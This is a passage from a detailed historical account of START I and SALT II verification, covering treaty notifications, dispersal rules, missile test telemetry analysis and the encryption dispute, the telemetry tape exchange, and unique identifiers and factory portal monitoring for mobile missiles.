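The Air Force also tracked every bomber, missile and silo by its own serial number. The treaty did not require this, and the central office removed the serial numbers before sending the messages abroad. For most weapons, the other side therefore received only types, quantities and locations. Mobile missiles were the exception, since some message formats had a separate field for the treaty's unique identifier.

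When a bomber took off for another base, its unit sent an internal departure message (format 951), and an internal arrival message (format 952) followed the landing. If the bomber stayed more than 24 hours, the treaty partners received a format 30 notification of the visit and a format 31 notification of its end. The 24-hour limit ran from the time of arrival, so the Air Force needed the internal messages to know when a visit became reportable.

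Staff kept spreadsheets that listed the next message due in each sequence. For the elimination of a bomber, for example, format 54 announced the plan. Format 57 then reported the start of the work if no inspectors were present, format 61 reported its completion, and format 3 recorded the change in data. A gap in the row alerted staff to a missing message before the other side noticed.

Weapons that would never fly again also required paperwork. The Air Force listed more than 40 sites with weapons on permanent display, including museums in the United States and one in Seoul. It also had to keep track of ground trainers, repair plants and storage depots. The Poseidon mock-up missing from the American list shows how easily a government could overlook such an object.

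### Suspension during a dispersal

In a crisis, either side could send its mobile launchers, missile submarines and bombers away from their bases to make them harder to destroy. The treaty called this an operational dispersal. Reporting the weapons' positions would have defeated the purpose, so the dispersing side could suspend any combination of notifications, displays and inspections.

The US State Department text still required a message within 18 hours of the start of a dispersal, including the reasons for it. Missile launch notifications also continued, because a separate 1988 agreement required them. If the dispersing side kept converting or eliminating weapons, it still had to report that work. Satellite monitoring could continue, but without most of the messages that explained the images.

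The treaty set no time limit on a dispersal. The dispersing side decided when to end it, but had to be in compliance with the treaty when it declared the end. It then had three days to send either every notification it had withheld or a new full set of data, together with notifications of any movements still under way. If it chose the new data, it still had to send the withheld notifications about throw-weight, flight tests and new weapon types.

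The owner's choice affected how complete the other side's records were. Suppose the dispersal lasts the whole six months of the earlier example and the owner chooses to send new data. The other side knows the opening stock of 300, the 20 eliminations, the four launches and the closing stock of 287. From these it can calculate that production exceeded accidental losses by 11 missiles. But it cannot tell from the messages whether the owner built 12 and lost one, or built 15 and lost four. It also has no record of completed movements between bases.

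Within three days of the end of the dispersal, the owner also had to list every heavy bomber that was not at its base and name the airfield where it was. If a bomber was outside national territory, a general location was enough, but the parties had to begin diplomatic consultations.

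## What missile test telemetry shows, and the dispute over encryption

Much of the outside evidence on how much a missile could lift and how it released its warheads came from the telemetry it broadcast during tests. Notifications of missile tests did not include this information. The two governments had argued about access to the telemetry since the 1970s.

### Why a missile broadcasts its own measurements

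Designers have no cable connection to a missile after launch and may recover little of it afterwards. They therefore fit it with sensors for measurements such as acceleration, pressure and fuel flow, and the missile radios the readings to ground stations along its route. *Telemetry Analysis*, a secret 1964 article by David Brandwein for CIA readers, explained how a rival could use the same signals.

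A rival monitoring a missile test can usually pick up the signal only while the missile is above its receivers' horizon, so it often misses the launch. It also lacks the tester's list of which channel carries which measurement, and the conversion factors that turn a line on a chart into units of pressure or acceleration.

The United States built a large network to deal with the first problem. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, took charge of the military's telemetry collection in 1959, according to *Telemetry Intelligence (TELINT) During the Cold War* (Bernard, 2016). Soviet test missiles often came down on the Kamchatka peninsula, within reach of a receiving system the agency installed on Shemya Island in the late 1960s. Ships, aircraft and satellites also collected signals. In 1964 the Defense Department set up a center to alert all these collectors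 to upcoming tests.

The second problem was working out what each channel measured, which took physics and guesswork. Every test needs certain basic measurements, so analysts knew roughly what to look for. At constant thrust, a missile's acceleration rises along a curve of known shape as it burns fuel and gets lighter. A channel that followed this curve was probably acceleration. A second channel that had the same small irregularities but not the same curve was probably engine pressure. Engine shutdown also helped, because fuel pressures fall to zero in under a second while a heavy turbine takes four to eight seconds to stop.

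### Reading an acceleration record

Brandwein considered acceleration the single most useful measurement. His article includes a typical record for a two-stage missile:

| Seconds after launch | Change in the record | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Acceleration stops | First stage shuts down |
| 105 | Acceleration resumes | Second stage ignites after a five-second coast |
| 250 | Acceleration falls to a low level | Main engine stops, small steering engines keep firing |
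| 260 | Low acceleration ends | Steering engines stop |
| 270 | Brief negative reading | Small rockets push the empty stage away from the payload |

The record also sets an upper limit on the payload's weight. The second stage burned fuel for 145 seconds, stopping at 250 seconds. If it had kept losing mass at the same rate, its weight would have reached zero 58 seconds later, at 308 seconds. The weight remaining at 250 seconds was therefore 58/145, or 40 per cent, of the weight of the fuel burned. That remainder includes the empty stage, so the payload must weigh less than this.

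This is only a ratio, but Brandwein described several ways to convert ratios to kilograms, most of them for liquid-fuelled missiles. Fuel sloshes in a tank at a rate that depends on the tank's diameter and the missile's acceleration. The longer the pipe from the upper tank, the lower the pitch at which it vibrates, so the pitch gives the length of the lower tank. The rates at which the two tanks empty help identify the propellants. From the tank sizes, propellants and burning time, an analyst can calculate how much fuel the engine uses per second, and from that its thrust and the stage's starting weight.

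Analysts also needed a scale for the acceleration channel. On rare occasions the atmosphere bent the radio signal enough for them to receive it while the missile was still on the pad. The instrument then registered exactly one g, the normal pull of gravity, which they could use to calibrate the rest of the record. Otherwise they had to reconstruct the whole trajectory by computer. Brandwein warned that one wrong conclusion would carry over into the next.

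### From a jump in acceleration to a released mass

The same physics applies when a dispensing mechanism releases a reentry vehicle. If its motor keeps pushing with the same force, the lighter mechanism accelerates faster after the release. Force equals mass times acceleration, so:

released mass = earlier mass × (1 − earlier acceleration ÷ later acceleration)

If a hypothetical mechanism weighs 2,000 kilograms with its load, and its acceleration rises from 1.00 to 1.05 metres per second squared after a release, the released mass is 2,000 × (1 − 1.00/1.05), or about 95 kilograms.

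The two accelerations show only that the mechanism lost about 4.8 per cent of its mass. To calculate the loss as 95 kilograms, the analyst must know the starting mass or the thrust from another source. Dividing a thrust of 2,000 newtons by the first acceleration gives the starting mass of 2,000 kilograms. If the estimate of the starting mass is 10 per cent too high, the calculated loss is also 10 per cent too high.

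Small errors in acceleration matter more. If the second reading could be between 1.045 and 1.055, the released mass could be between 86 and 104 kilograms. The motor also burns fuel between the two readings. With an exhaust speed of 2,800 metres per second, it would burn about 0.7 kilograms a second, so readings taken ten seconds apart would include about 7 kilograms of fuel in the apparent mass of the reentry vehicle.

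Later releases produce bigger jumps. A second vehicle of the same mass would raise the acceleration from 1.05 to about 1.11, and a third to about 1.17. The number and timing of the jumps show how many objects the mechanism released and in what order, even if the analyst does not know any of the masses in kilograms. They do not show whether an object was a reentry vehicle or a decoy. A simulated release causes no jump because nothing leaves the mechanism. The analyst has to recognise it from the mechanism's manoeuvres.

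Throw-weight follows from similar calculations. The 2,000 kilograms in the example is roughly what START I counted as throw-weight in that test.

### The 40 per cent rule

For most new missile types, START I set a minimum warhead count by dividing 40 per cent of the missile's throw-weight by the weight of its lightest tested reentry vehicle. For example, if a missile had a throw-weight of 1,200 kilograms and its lightest tested reentry vehicle weighed 110 kilograms, the calculation would be 480 divided by 110, or 4.36, and each missile of that type would count as at least four warheads. It would still count as four if the owner had tested it with only three reentry vehicles, but as six if the owner had tested it with six.

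In this example, the minimum is four for any reentry vehicle from 96 kilograms up to just under 120. If analysts mistakenly put the weight at 125 kilograms, they would get a minimum of three, and at 95 kilograms they would get five. An error of about 14 per cent in either direction could therefore change the count for each missile by one, which across several hundred missiles could add or remove several hundred attributed warheads.

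The U.S. Department of State text rounds to the nearest integer "that is smaller than the result". Read literally, this would give a missile with a 120-kilogram reentry vehicle a minimum of three, even though the division gives exactly four.

The parties had to decide in the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission whether the 40 per cent rule applied to a multiple-warhead missile with a "fundamentally new" front section. Each party could have at most two such types. Until the parties agreed, the missile counted as carrying the largest number of reentry vehicles used in any of its tests. Decoy releases did not count, as long as the procedure differed from the one for reentry vehicles. An observer therefore needed enough detail from the test to distinguish the two procedures.

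### The partial restriction in SALT II

SALT II had already set limits that were hard to check without telemetry. It allowed each side one new type of light ICBM. A missile counted as new if its length, diameter, launch weight or throw-weight differed from an existing type's by more than 5 per cent, or if it had a different number of stages or kind of propellant. If an existing type carried a single reentry vehicle on a mechanism that could manoeuvre after the main engines stopped, the reentry vehicle had to make up at least half the throw-weight, so that the owner couldn't quickly add more warheads.

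In July 1978, during the negotiations, the Soviet Union used a complex code to hide data from warheads in tests over the Pacific, according to Time magazine. The United States wanted a rule against this. *Telegram From Secretary of State Vance to the Department of State* (1978) reports on Secretary of State Cyrus Vance's talks with Soviet Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko on 22 December. Gromyko was willing to accept an obligation and said that disputes about it could go to the Standing Consultative Commission, which handled compliance questions under the SALT agreements. But he had not withdrawn the Soviet claim that telemetry was irrelevant to verification.

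The next day, Vance told Gromyko that the coding practice of 29 July would impede verification even under the Soviet wording. Vance reported that Gromyko did not contradict him (*Message From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter*, 1978). The Americans could treat this silence as consent, but the Soviets had not given a written example of forbidden encryption.

The final text, which Bernard quotes, let each side transmit its telemetry by various methods, including encryption, but banned deliberate denial of telemetric information "whenever such denial impedes verification of compliance" with the treaty. The ban also covered methods of denial other than encryption. Robinson, in *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass*, reported that the Soviet Union was developing on-board tape recorders that would parachute to earth after a test, so that a missile would not need to broadcast its data.

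Accounts differ on why the negotiators did not ban all encryption. *Two Sticking Points of SALT*, a press article, says American negotiators argued that the Soviets would never accept a complete ban. *SALT Shakers*, another press article, says that both countries wanted to keep the right to encrypt, and that more specific limits would have required the United States to disclose what its intelligence services could do. Some evidence supports the claim that the American side had its own interest in encryption. In the undated *Note to Mr. Duckett from David S. Brandwein*, Brandwein told a CIA superior that he was "really worried" about the US Air Force's plans to encrypt its telemetry and wanted the plans changed.

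### American charges and Soviet replies

The dispute over the clause began before the treaty was signed. *U.S. Warns Russians to Stop Encoding Missile Data*, a press report, says that after a Soviet test in December 1978, the United States told Moscow that hiding test data in the same way would violate the new treaty. *Despite Earlier American Complaints, Soviet Encoded Missile Test Signals* reports that, in the American view, the clause banned encoding data from tests of new or modified missiles.

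The Soviet Union reportedly encrypted much more of its missile test telemetry from about 1981. In January 1984 President Reagan told Congress that this violated SALT II, according to the text published by the Reagan Library (1984). SALT II was signed but unratified, and his administration argued that signing it had legally obliged the Soviet Union not to defeat its purpose. The administration said this duty ended in 1981, when the United States made clear that it would not ratify the treaty, and it treated Soviet encryption after that as a breach of a political commitment.

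The administration connected the charge to a new Soviet missile, the SS-X-25 (the X marked a missile still in testing). The Soviet Union had declared another missile, the SS-X-24, as its one permitted new type, and argued that the SS-X-25 was not new under the treaty. The Americans replied that, in that case, the SS-X-25 broke the rule for existing types, because its reentry vehicle weighed less than half its throw-weight. They based this on the only test for which they had data. The other tests evidently did not yield the ratio, which supports the complaint about encryption but weakens the charge about the reentry vehicle.

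Reagan repeated the encryption finding in February 1985 and said that the Soviet Union had given no satisfactory explanation, according to the Reagan Library (1985). He also changed his finding that the SS-X-25 was a second new type from a "probable" violation to a definite one. These American documents contain little of the Soviet case beyond the arguments already described. The Soviet government also accused the United States of not complying, and a critic of SALT II discussed those accusations in the Congressional Record. The same critic claimed that the Soviets were encrypting 95 to 100 per cent of their telemetry, but this was not an official finding.

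Many American specialists doubted the charges. The Federation of American Scientists' *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984) found "much less than meets the eye" in them as a whole, though it agreed that the Soviets were exploiting loopholes and ambiguities on encryption. An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (1986) claimed that most arms-control experts disputed President Reagan's conclusions on encryption, the SS-25 and a Soviet radar. In May 1986 Reagan decided to stop basing American forces on the SALT limits. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation lists encryption among his reasons.

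### Why "impedes verification" invited argument

To apply the SALT II clause, a government had to decide which measurements the other side needed and whether it could get them another way. Suppose the Soviet Union encrypted ten of forty channels and said they carried only engine temperatures, which the treaty did not limit. The United States could not check this without reading the channels. It could reply that it no longer had enough data to calculate throw-weight, but to prove this it would have to explain what its radars and receivers could and couldn't measure. That would show the Soviets which data to hide next time.

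In *Engineer Memoirs*, an American participant who opposed SALT II calls the December 1978 compromise a "Catch 22", presumably because of this circularity. Officials in both the Carter and Reagan administrations conceded that deciding when encryption went too far was a "judgment call". The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* points out that even complete data leave some uncertainty, so some judgment is unavoidable. But SALT II required a judgment about whether the data were sufficient before the two sides could discuss what the data showed.

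It was also unclear how much telemetry would have settled even without encryption. *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification*, by a critic, claims that before large-scale encryption began, analysts needed more than two years to establish the characteristics of the SS-19. It adds that American estimates of the volume of existing Soviet missiles were uncertain by about 10 per cent, while compliance with SALT II depended on changes of 5 per cent. This uncertainty is a serious problem if the errors in the estimates for the two missiles being compared are independent, but less so if the same method overestimates both by a similar percentage, because the ratio between them may then be fairly accurate.

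### What American collectors wanted from START

START I replaced the conditional rule with a general ban on encryption, with limited exceptions. But a tester can also hinder eavesdroppers by transmitting at lower power or changing the form of the signal. In November 1990, National Security Council staff asked what the intelligence agencies would want if the treaty specified the characteristics of Soviet broadcasts. The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which ran American spy satellites, answered on 29 November. The declassified file is the NRO's *Telemetry Parameter Definitions for START* (1990).

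The NRO wanted the Soviets, at a minimum, to keep their existing practices on transmitter power and signal characteristics. Under those practices, American satellites collected data that were "adequate but not robust", either over the length of a test or from one launch to the next. The office therefore wanted any new position to improve collection. It specified signal characteristics that would keep the share of wrongly received digits acceptably low in a high percentage of tests. Censors removed the values from the released copy.

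The NRO also wanted the two sides to exchange tapes and information about the signals, to supplement its own collection. It did not explain why, but one advantage is that a government with its own recording can check whether the tape it receives is complete.

American officials disagreed about how specific the treaty should be. NSA director Admiral Studeman favoured negotiating detailed technical values from the start. The NRO preferred to require practices "sufficient" for the other side to monitor the treaty, with "sufficient" defined as current practice on power and modulation (the way a radio signal carries data). The two sides would hold technical talks if conditions changed.

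On its own, "sufficient" would have caused the same arguments as "impedes verification", because what counts as sufficient depends on what the receiving side needs. The reference to current practice made the standard more concrete, since both governments could compare a new broadcast with recordings of earlier ones. The United States would also not have to give the Soviets a list of the signal characteristics its satellites needed. Soviet experts were due in about ten days, and the National Security Council wanted both options ready.

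## The encryption ban and the exchange of telemetry tapes

SALT II had banned hiding test data only when doing so impeded verification. Article X of START I dropped that condition and required each side to broadcast all its telemetry from every flight test of an ICBM or SLBM, with a few exceptions. After the test, the side that conducted it had to give the other side recordings of the telemetry and the information needed to read them.

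### Rules for the broadcast

The country testing a missile decided which measurements to make during a flight and how to process and transmit them. But it had to make some measurements on board and broadcast all the data it obtained from them. According to the official commentary on the Federation of American Scientists site, a country therefore could not withhold a tape on the grounds that its missile had broadcast nothing.

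Article X also banned any activity that denied the other side full access to the telemetry. It named four such activities, including encryption, which makes the data look random to outsiders; jamming, which creates interference on the broadcast frequencies; and narrow directional beaming, which aims the signal so that only receivers in a few places can pick it up. In a joint statement of 29 July 1991, the two sides said they wanted the signals to radiate in nearly all directions.

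The fourth activity was encapsulation, which means recording data on board for later recovery instead of broadcasting them. The ban covered recoverable reentry vehicles and capsules that a missile ejects in flight. It would have applied to the parachuting tape recorders that the Soviet Union was reportedly developing in the SALT II years. The four activities were examples, so a new method would also be banned if it denied full access to the data.

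Reentry vehicles can have their own transmitters, and Article X banned testers from using these transmitters to send data about the missile's stages or dispensing mechanism. Testers might otherwise have been tempted to do so, because the treaty gave reentry vehicle telemetry more protection than other telemetry. They could sometimes encrypt or encapsulate it, and they never had to explain its format.

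The two governments also promised, as a gesture of goodwill, to stop all encryption and jamming of flight tests on 28 November 1991, 120 days after signing the treaty. The promise would last for a year or until the treaty entered into force, whichever came first. The treaty did not enter into force until December 1994, so the promise would have expired about two years earlier unless the governments renewed it.

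### One flight test, from launch to reply

The tester gave notice of the launch, which helped the other side prepare its receivers. After the flight, the tester had to deliver the tapes, a summary of each tape, the interpretive data and a profile of the missile's acceleration. The U.S. State Department's *Provision of Tapes and Data Associated with the Analysis of Telemetric Information* required all of these to arrive together. The materials travelled through diplomatic channels because the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers handled only messages.

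The table follows a test on 1 March, assuming that each side uses all the time it has.

| Step | Original deadline | Date | Later deadline | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tester delivers tapes and data | 50 days after the test | 20 April | 65 days | 5 May |
| Receiving side complains about the tapes | 45 days after receiving them | 4 June | 60 days | 4 July |
| Tester replies | 30 days after receiving the complaint | 4 July | 45 days | 18 August |

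The Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission added 15 days to each step, though not all at once. The version of the *Protocol on Telemetric Information* published by the Federation of American Scientists has the 65-day deadline for tapes and data but still has the 30-day deadline for replies. The U.S. State Department's version, revised in May 2002, has 65 days for tapes and data and 45 for replies. The receiving side could now wait as long as 170 days after a test for a reply about a bad tape, compared with 125 under the original rules.

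The testing side had to give the other side all the recorded information, but not every tape. If several ground stations had recorded the same signal, it could merge their recordings and leave out the duplicates, and it could send copies. The summary gave the missile type, the date, the recorder and the tape speed, and for each track the recording period and broadcast frequency. It also had to list any periods when the recording was missing or poor and, where possible, explain them.

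The receiving side might find other faults in a tape, such as damage from copying or shipping. The tester had to send new copies only "if possible", so it could answer a complaint with an explanation alone. If the receiving side was not satisfied, it could raise the matter in the commission.

### Frames, words and bits

A digital telemetry tape holds a long string of ones and zeros, called bits. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information*, telemetry equipment usually groups bits into words and words into frames. A fixed pattern of synchronisation bits marks where a frame begins or ends. Without it, a reader could divide the string in the wrong places and misread the measurements.

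Suppose a missile sends 10-bit words, 64 words to a frame and 50 frames a second, or 32,000 bits a second. The first word of each frame is the synchronisation pattern, and the seventeenth is the missile's acceleration. In one frame, the seventeenth word is 0110100111. If the first bit has the highest value, this is 423. If the last bit has the highest value, it is 918. With a conversion factor of 0.1, the acceleration is either 42.3 or 91.8 metres per second squared.

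The tester therefore had to give the order of the bits, the sizes of words and frames, the frame rate and the position of the synchronisation bits. It had to explain how it represented negative numbers and whether it had compressed the data or added error correction. It also had to describe any measurements that took turns in the same position and any changes to the frame's layout during the flight.

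This description covered all broadcasts except those from reentry vehicles. The tester had to give names and conversion factors for far fewer measurements, namely those needed to determine:

- the acceleration of the stages and the dispensing mechanism
- the times at which they separated
- the times at which the missile commanded the separation of each reentry vehicle and released it

Every other measurement needed only a label. An American analyst might get a clean series of numbers for channel 31 without learning that they showed the temperature of a fuel pump. To identify the channel, the analyst would still have to do the kind of detective work Brandwein described in 1964.

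This split avoided the worst problem with the SALT II clause, which was that the two sides had to argue about whether a channel was relevant before the other side could see it. Because the tester now broadcast every channel, the two sides only had to agree, once, on which measurements it would explain.

The commission later reduced the paperwork. If the format had not changed since an earlier test, the tester could refer to the interpretive data it had already supplied. If part of the format had changed, the other side could ask for a complete new set, which was due within 30 days.

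### The acceleration profile

The tester also had to calculate and hand over a profile of the missile's acceleration in three dimensions, with values at least five times a second and a precision better than 0.1 metres per second squared. The tester had to use all relevant measurements, including those it made from outside the missile. According to the Federation of American Scientists commentary, the profile helped the other side analyse throw-weight and the number of real and simulated releases.

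The required precision was not always enough to show a release clearly. In the earlier example, the first release raised the dispensing mechanism's acceleration from 1.00 to 1.05 metres per second squared, a rise of only half the error the protocol allowed. If the errors were random, an analyst could average the 50 readings from ten seconds of flight, which would reduce a typical error of 0.1 to about 0.014 and make the rise visible. A slow drift in the readings could still hide it, so the analyst would also want the original acceleration channel and the release times from the tape.

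The profile had to continue for at least ten seconds after the last procedure for releasing reentry vehicles. This made it harder to conceal an extra release by ending the record early. The tester could end the profile sooner if the dispensing mechanism no longer responded to control signals, but had to give that as the reason.

### When a tester could encrypt or encapsulate

Article X allowed encapsulation or encryption in at most eleven flight tests a year, with each year counted from the anniversary of the treaty's entry into force. No more than four of these could involve any one missile type that had ever flown with a dispensing mechanism. A test that used both methods counted as two toward each limit.

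| | Encapsulation | Encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Missile types | Any | Former and retired types, and one existing type |
| Extra yearly limit | None | Two tests of the existing type |
| Data | Reentry-vehicle measurements during the plasma phase | Data about the front section after it has separated |
| Special case | Minuteman II: reentry-vehicle measurements throughout the flight | None |

The plasma phase is the part of reentry when friction with the air surrounds the reentry vehicle with electrically charged particles, which block radio signals. A tester that wants measurements from this phase has to record them on board, so the exception withheld little data that the other side could otherwise have received. The tester had to hand over any recording it recovered.

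Where possible, the same reentry vehicle also had to broadcast its measurements from before and after the plasma phase. After that phase, it had to broadcast some of the measurements it had recorded while surrounded by plasma. This was impossible if the plasma lasted until the vehicle hit the ground. The tester did not have to install a transmitter just for these broadcasts.

The American Minuteman II had an exception because its designers had built it to record reentry-vehicle data throughout the flight. Changing such an old system would have been difficult and expensive, according to the official commentary.

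The right to encrypt was narrower. It covered only the front section, including the reentry vehicles and any attached cameras or sensors, and only after these had separated from the dispensing mechanism, or from the last stage if the missile had no such mechanism. Former and retired types qualified, presumably because missiles that had left service mattered less to the treaty's limits.

A country had to announce which one existing missile type it would exempt from the encryption ban at least 30 days before the first encrypted test. It could not switch to another type until it had retired the first, and the replacement also had to be a type that existed when the treaty entered into force. This stopped a country from moving the exemption to whichever missile it most wanted to hide.

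Neither side could ever encrypt data about the stages or the dispensing mechanism. The other side needed this data to estimate throw-weight and count releases. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation considers START I telemetry useful for following Russian missile development and checking that Moscow did not add warheads to existing missile types. Telemetry was no longer needed for those purposes under New START, which has a simpler, less demanding exchange.

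The tapes still had to include encrypted broadcasts. In the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission's *Provision of Summaries for Tapes That Contain a Recording of Telemetric Information* (1994), the five parties agreed that the summaries could leave out track numbers and encoding details for the encrypted parts. They signed it on 3 November, a month before the treaty entered into force.

### Checking the tapes against intercepts

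Each government had good reason to keep its own receivers running after the exchange began. The other side could edit a tape before handing it over, but not a broadcast that those receivers had already recorded, and it might not know how much of the broadcast they had picked up.

Suppose American ships and satellites pick up a Soviet missile's signal from 90 to 270 seconds after launch, and the Soviet tape covers the whole flight. Analysts can use the synchronisation bits to line up the two recordings and compare them bit by bit. A match is good evidence that the tape is genuine for those three minutes. The tape also gives them the first 90 seconds, when the missile was below the horizon, and fills any gaps caused by a weak signal.

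The Soviet side might guess that nobody had recorded the first 90 seconds and alter only the data from that period. But the altered data would have to fit the genuine data that followed. If they understated the acceleration by 1 metre per second squared throughout, the missile's calculated speed at 90 seconds would be 90 metres per second too low. A radar tracking the missile from then on could reveal the difference. A false conversion factor would cause a similar mismatch, because it would change the calculated speed for the whole flight.

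The tapes could also improve later interceptions. The summary listed the broadcast frequencies, so if American receivers had missed one, operators could listen for it during the next test.

Intercepts were less help with encapsulated data, because the missile did not broadcast the data as it recorded them. The commentary on the Federation of American Scientists site gives this as a reason for the broadcasts around the plasma phase, which help the monitoring side verify that the tapes are authentic. If a reentry vehicle repeats part of its recording by radio, the other side can compare that part with the tape. The rest remains unchecked, but it contains only reentry-vehicle measurements unless the tester recorded more than the treaty allowed. In that case, the missing broadcast might attract attention, particularly if a channel that normally carried data about the dispensing mechanism had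 gone silent.

### Supplying the playback equipment

The two countries recorded telemetry on different machines, so each needed the other's equipment to play the tapes. The protocol called for initial playback demonstrations within 120 days of signature. Two days before that deadline, the American and Soviet representatives in Geneva exchanged letters on how to conduct them. The U.S. State Department published the letters as *Telemetric Playback Demonstration* (1991).

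Up to 17 visitors could attend. The host had to play a recording that represented a flight from launch to impact, answer questions about playback, and let the visitors take the tapes home. It also had to provide sample interpretive data and a sample acceleration profile. This gave each side a chance to find problems before the exchange became compulsory.

At first, the protocol guaranteed only the opportunity to acquire the equipment, which could carry a charge. The commission later agreed that the United States and Russia would each supply and install its equipment in the other country at its own expense. The receiving country chose the site and paid for transport from the airport, training, repairs and spare parts.

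The U.S. State Department's *Provision and Installation of Equipment Necessary for and Equipment Related to Playback* lists the equipment each country supplied for playing back telemetry tapes. Russia supplied magnetic recorders and a signal conversion unit. The United States supplied a tape recorder and a time-code reader and, as a gesture of goodwill, added a telemetry receiver and other equipment. A later American addition included a Panasonic video recorder and an RCA colour monitor. After installation, representatives of both countries had to confirm in writing that the equipment worked.

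A new kind of tape or player required another demonstration at least 30 days before its first use in a flight test. If only the recording format changed, a written description 60 days ahead was enough. For training and repair visits, the U.S. State Department's *Annex 4 to the Telemetry Protocol* required a list of the maintenance staff at least 15 days before they arrived, and the host had seven days to object to any of them.

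Much of the work of making the telemetry exchange possible involved playback equipment. Nine of the 55 commission agreements on the U.S. Department of Defense list concern telemetry, and four of those deal with supplying or maintaining that equipment.

### What a tester could leave out

Article X did not require a country testing a missile to make any particular measurement. If the country removed a sensor, the other side had no right to the data that sensor would have produced. The rules on interpretive data did not change this, since they applied only to measurements the country had made.

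The acceleration profile was a partial safeguard because the tester had to provide one after every flight. If the tester had made no relevant measurements, either on board or from outside, it had to base the profile on engineering estimates. The other side could then check the profile only against its own radar data and whatever other telemetry it had, because the tape had no acceleration channel to compare it with.

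The official commentary calls this case unlikely, which seems right. Designers need measurements to learn why a test failed or how a missile performed, so leaving out a sensor would deprive the testing country of information too. That reasoning is weaker for a mature missile, whose designers may already know most of what they need.

Another possible weakness was that Article X set no minimum transmitter power and left the method of transmission to the tester, even though the NRO had worried about Soviet signals becoming harder to receive. A very weak signal might break the general ban on denying full access, but the two sides could disagree about whether the tester had weakened it on purpose. The tape would still contain the data that the tester's own stations had received, but the other side would have fewer intercepts to check it against.

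Outside researchers could not make this check because the US State Department annex on public release let the receiving side share the tapes only with officials who needed them for treaty work, unless the parties agreed otherwise. There seems to be no public record of how many tapes the parties exchanged under START I or how closely the tapes matched the intercepts.

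## Unique identifiers and the counting of mobile missiles

Telemetry helped each side estimate how many warheads a type of missile could carry, but not how many of those missiles the other side had. Missiles on trucks and trains were hard to count by satellite, so START I relied partly on a unique identifier on each missile.

### Why only mobile missiles had numbers

A road-mobile launcher was based in a restricted area of at most five square kilometres, which it shared with up to nine others. The surrounding deployment area could cover up to 125,000 square kilometres, slightly less than the area of England. The launcher could move around the deployment area for training or maintenance without notification. If satellites photographed a launcher in one place and a launcher in another place a week later, analysts could not easily tell whether they had seen one launcher or two.

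The missiles also mattered separately from their launchers, because a crew could fire one missile and then load a spare. The treaty banned reloading a mobile launcher in less than four hours. Each base could keep only two spare missiles of each mobile type and had to store them separately from any spare launchers.

The treaty capped non-deployed missiles for mobile launchers at 250, of which no more than 125 could be for missile trains. A missile counted toward the cap once it left the factory. If Russia had 240 of these missiles and received 15 more from the factory, it would exceed the cap by five and have to launch or destroy that many, unless it had new launchers to put them in. According to the official commentary on the Federation of American Scientists site, no other provision of the treaty required a party to destroy ballistic missiles. The other reductions applied to launchers and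 bombers.

The cap of 250 had one exception. If a side retired a type of mobile missile that had never been counted as carrying more than one warhead, the leftover missiles did not count toward the cap. In practice, this exception covered the Soviet SS-25, so Russia could have retired every SS-25 launcher and lawfully kept all the missiles in storage at permitted sites.

To check the cap, the United States had to count missiles as well as launchers, including missiles in sheds and sealed canisters. Unique identifiers made this easier because inspectors could recognise a missile they had already counted. New START later required them on other missiles and on bombers.

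Each American Peacekeeper, a ten-warhead missile, also had to carry a unique identifier, although all 50 in service were in silos. The United States had planned to put some on trains, and the treaty listed the Peacekeeper as a mobile type even though it had never been tested or deployed on a mobile launcher. Peacekeepers in silos did not count toward the limit of 1,100 warheads on mobile missiles. Inspectors could not read the identifiers on these missiles, because that would have required crews to pull the missiles out of the silos.

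### What Annex 6 required

The detailed rules are in an annex to the inspection protocol, the US State Department's *Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers*. The missile's owner applied the identifier using its own technology. The negotiators had in mind an ordinary factory serial number, like those on car engines or computer chips. Soviet negotiators said that their identifiers might be part of a longer number and that they would cover the rest. Under the official commentary, this was acceptable as long as inspectors could read the identifier.

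| Missile | Where the number went |
|---|---|
| In a launch canister, existing when the parties signed the treaty | Canister |
| In a launch canister, leaving the factory after signature | Canister and first stage |
| Without a launch canister, such as the Peacekeeper | First stage |

For missiles with two numbers, the owner had to declare which canister number belonged to which first-stage number, and could not change either afterwards. An inspector who later saw both could check that the missile was still in its original canister.

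Older missiles had no such pair. According to the Federation of American Scientists commentary, Soviet negotiators said they were not very certain of these missiles' first-stage numbers, and that opening the canisters to read them would be an unacceptable burden. They insisted throughout the talks that a canister was an inseparable part of its missile. The treaty partly adopted this view, counting a canister as holding a missile from the time it left the plant where it was loaded until the missile was launched or removed for elimination.

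The owner had 30 days from the treaty's entry into force to supply the identifying numbers of all missiles that existed when the treaty was signed. It had to supply the number of each later missile within five days of production.

Inspectors could read the numbers during several kinds of inspection, including those that checked declared data and those that followed a dispersal exercise. A member of the host's escort chose where the inspectors stood, but the spot had to allow an accurate reading. If part of the launcher hid the number, the owner had to repeat it somewhere visible.

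### Monitors at the factory exits

The factories open to permanent monitoring were two Soviet plants, at Votkinsk in Russia and Pavlograd in Ukraine, and one American plant, at Promontory in Utah. Under the US State Department's *Procedures for Continuous Monitoring*, monitors could confirm the number and types of missiles the host declared were leaving, and check that no others left.

The host had to give the monitors at least 30 minutes' notice before anything large enough to be or contain a missile reached the main exit, or portal. It had to state whether the shipment was a missile and, if so, its type. Each canister could hold only one missile. The host also told the monitors the missile's number, which they could read on the canister before it left.

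A truck or crate that supposedly held no missile could still be large enough to hide one. The host could choose how to show that it held none, for example by letting the monitors measure it or look inside. The host could also have a vehicle weighed or a container scanned with imaging equipment, but scanning required six months' notice because the equipment took time to install. Monitors also measured vehicles at the other road exits and sent any large enough to hide a missile to the portal.

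Both sides planned to use cameras and automatic or remote measuring equipment. The United States chose motion-detecting video cameras to watch the rest of the perimeter, while the Soviet Union chose sensors that detected changes in fence tension, so the Soviet equipment for surveying the American site included a device for measuring the tension of the plant's chain-link fence.

A country could also try to assemble missiles secretly from parts made at a monitored plant. The treaty therefore restricted where the solid-fuel motors for the missiles' first stages could go. With few exceptions, a motor with its nozzle attached could leave the plant only as part of a complete first stage or missile. At plants making mobile missiles with several warheads, monitors could inspect a total of up to five containers or vehicles a year for such motors. Inspectors looked for secret assembly at certain other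 plants through suspect-site inspections.

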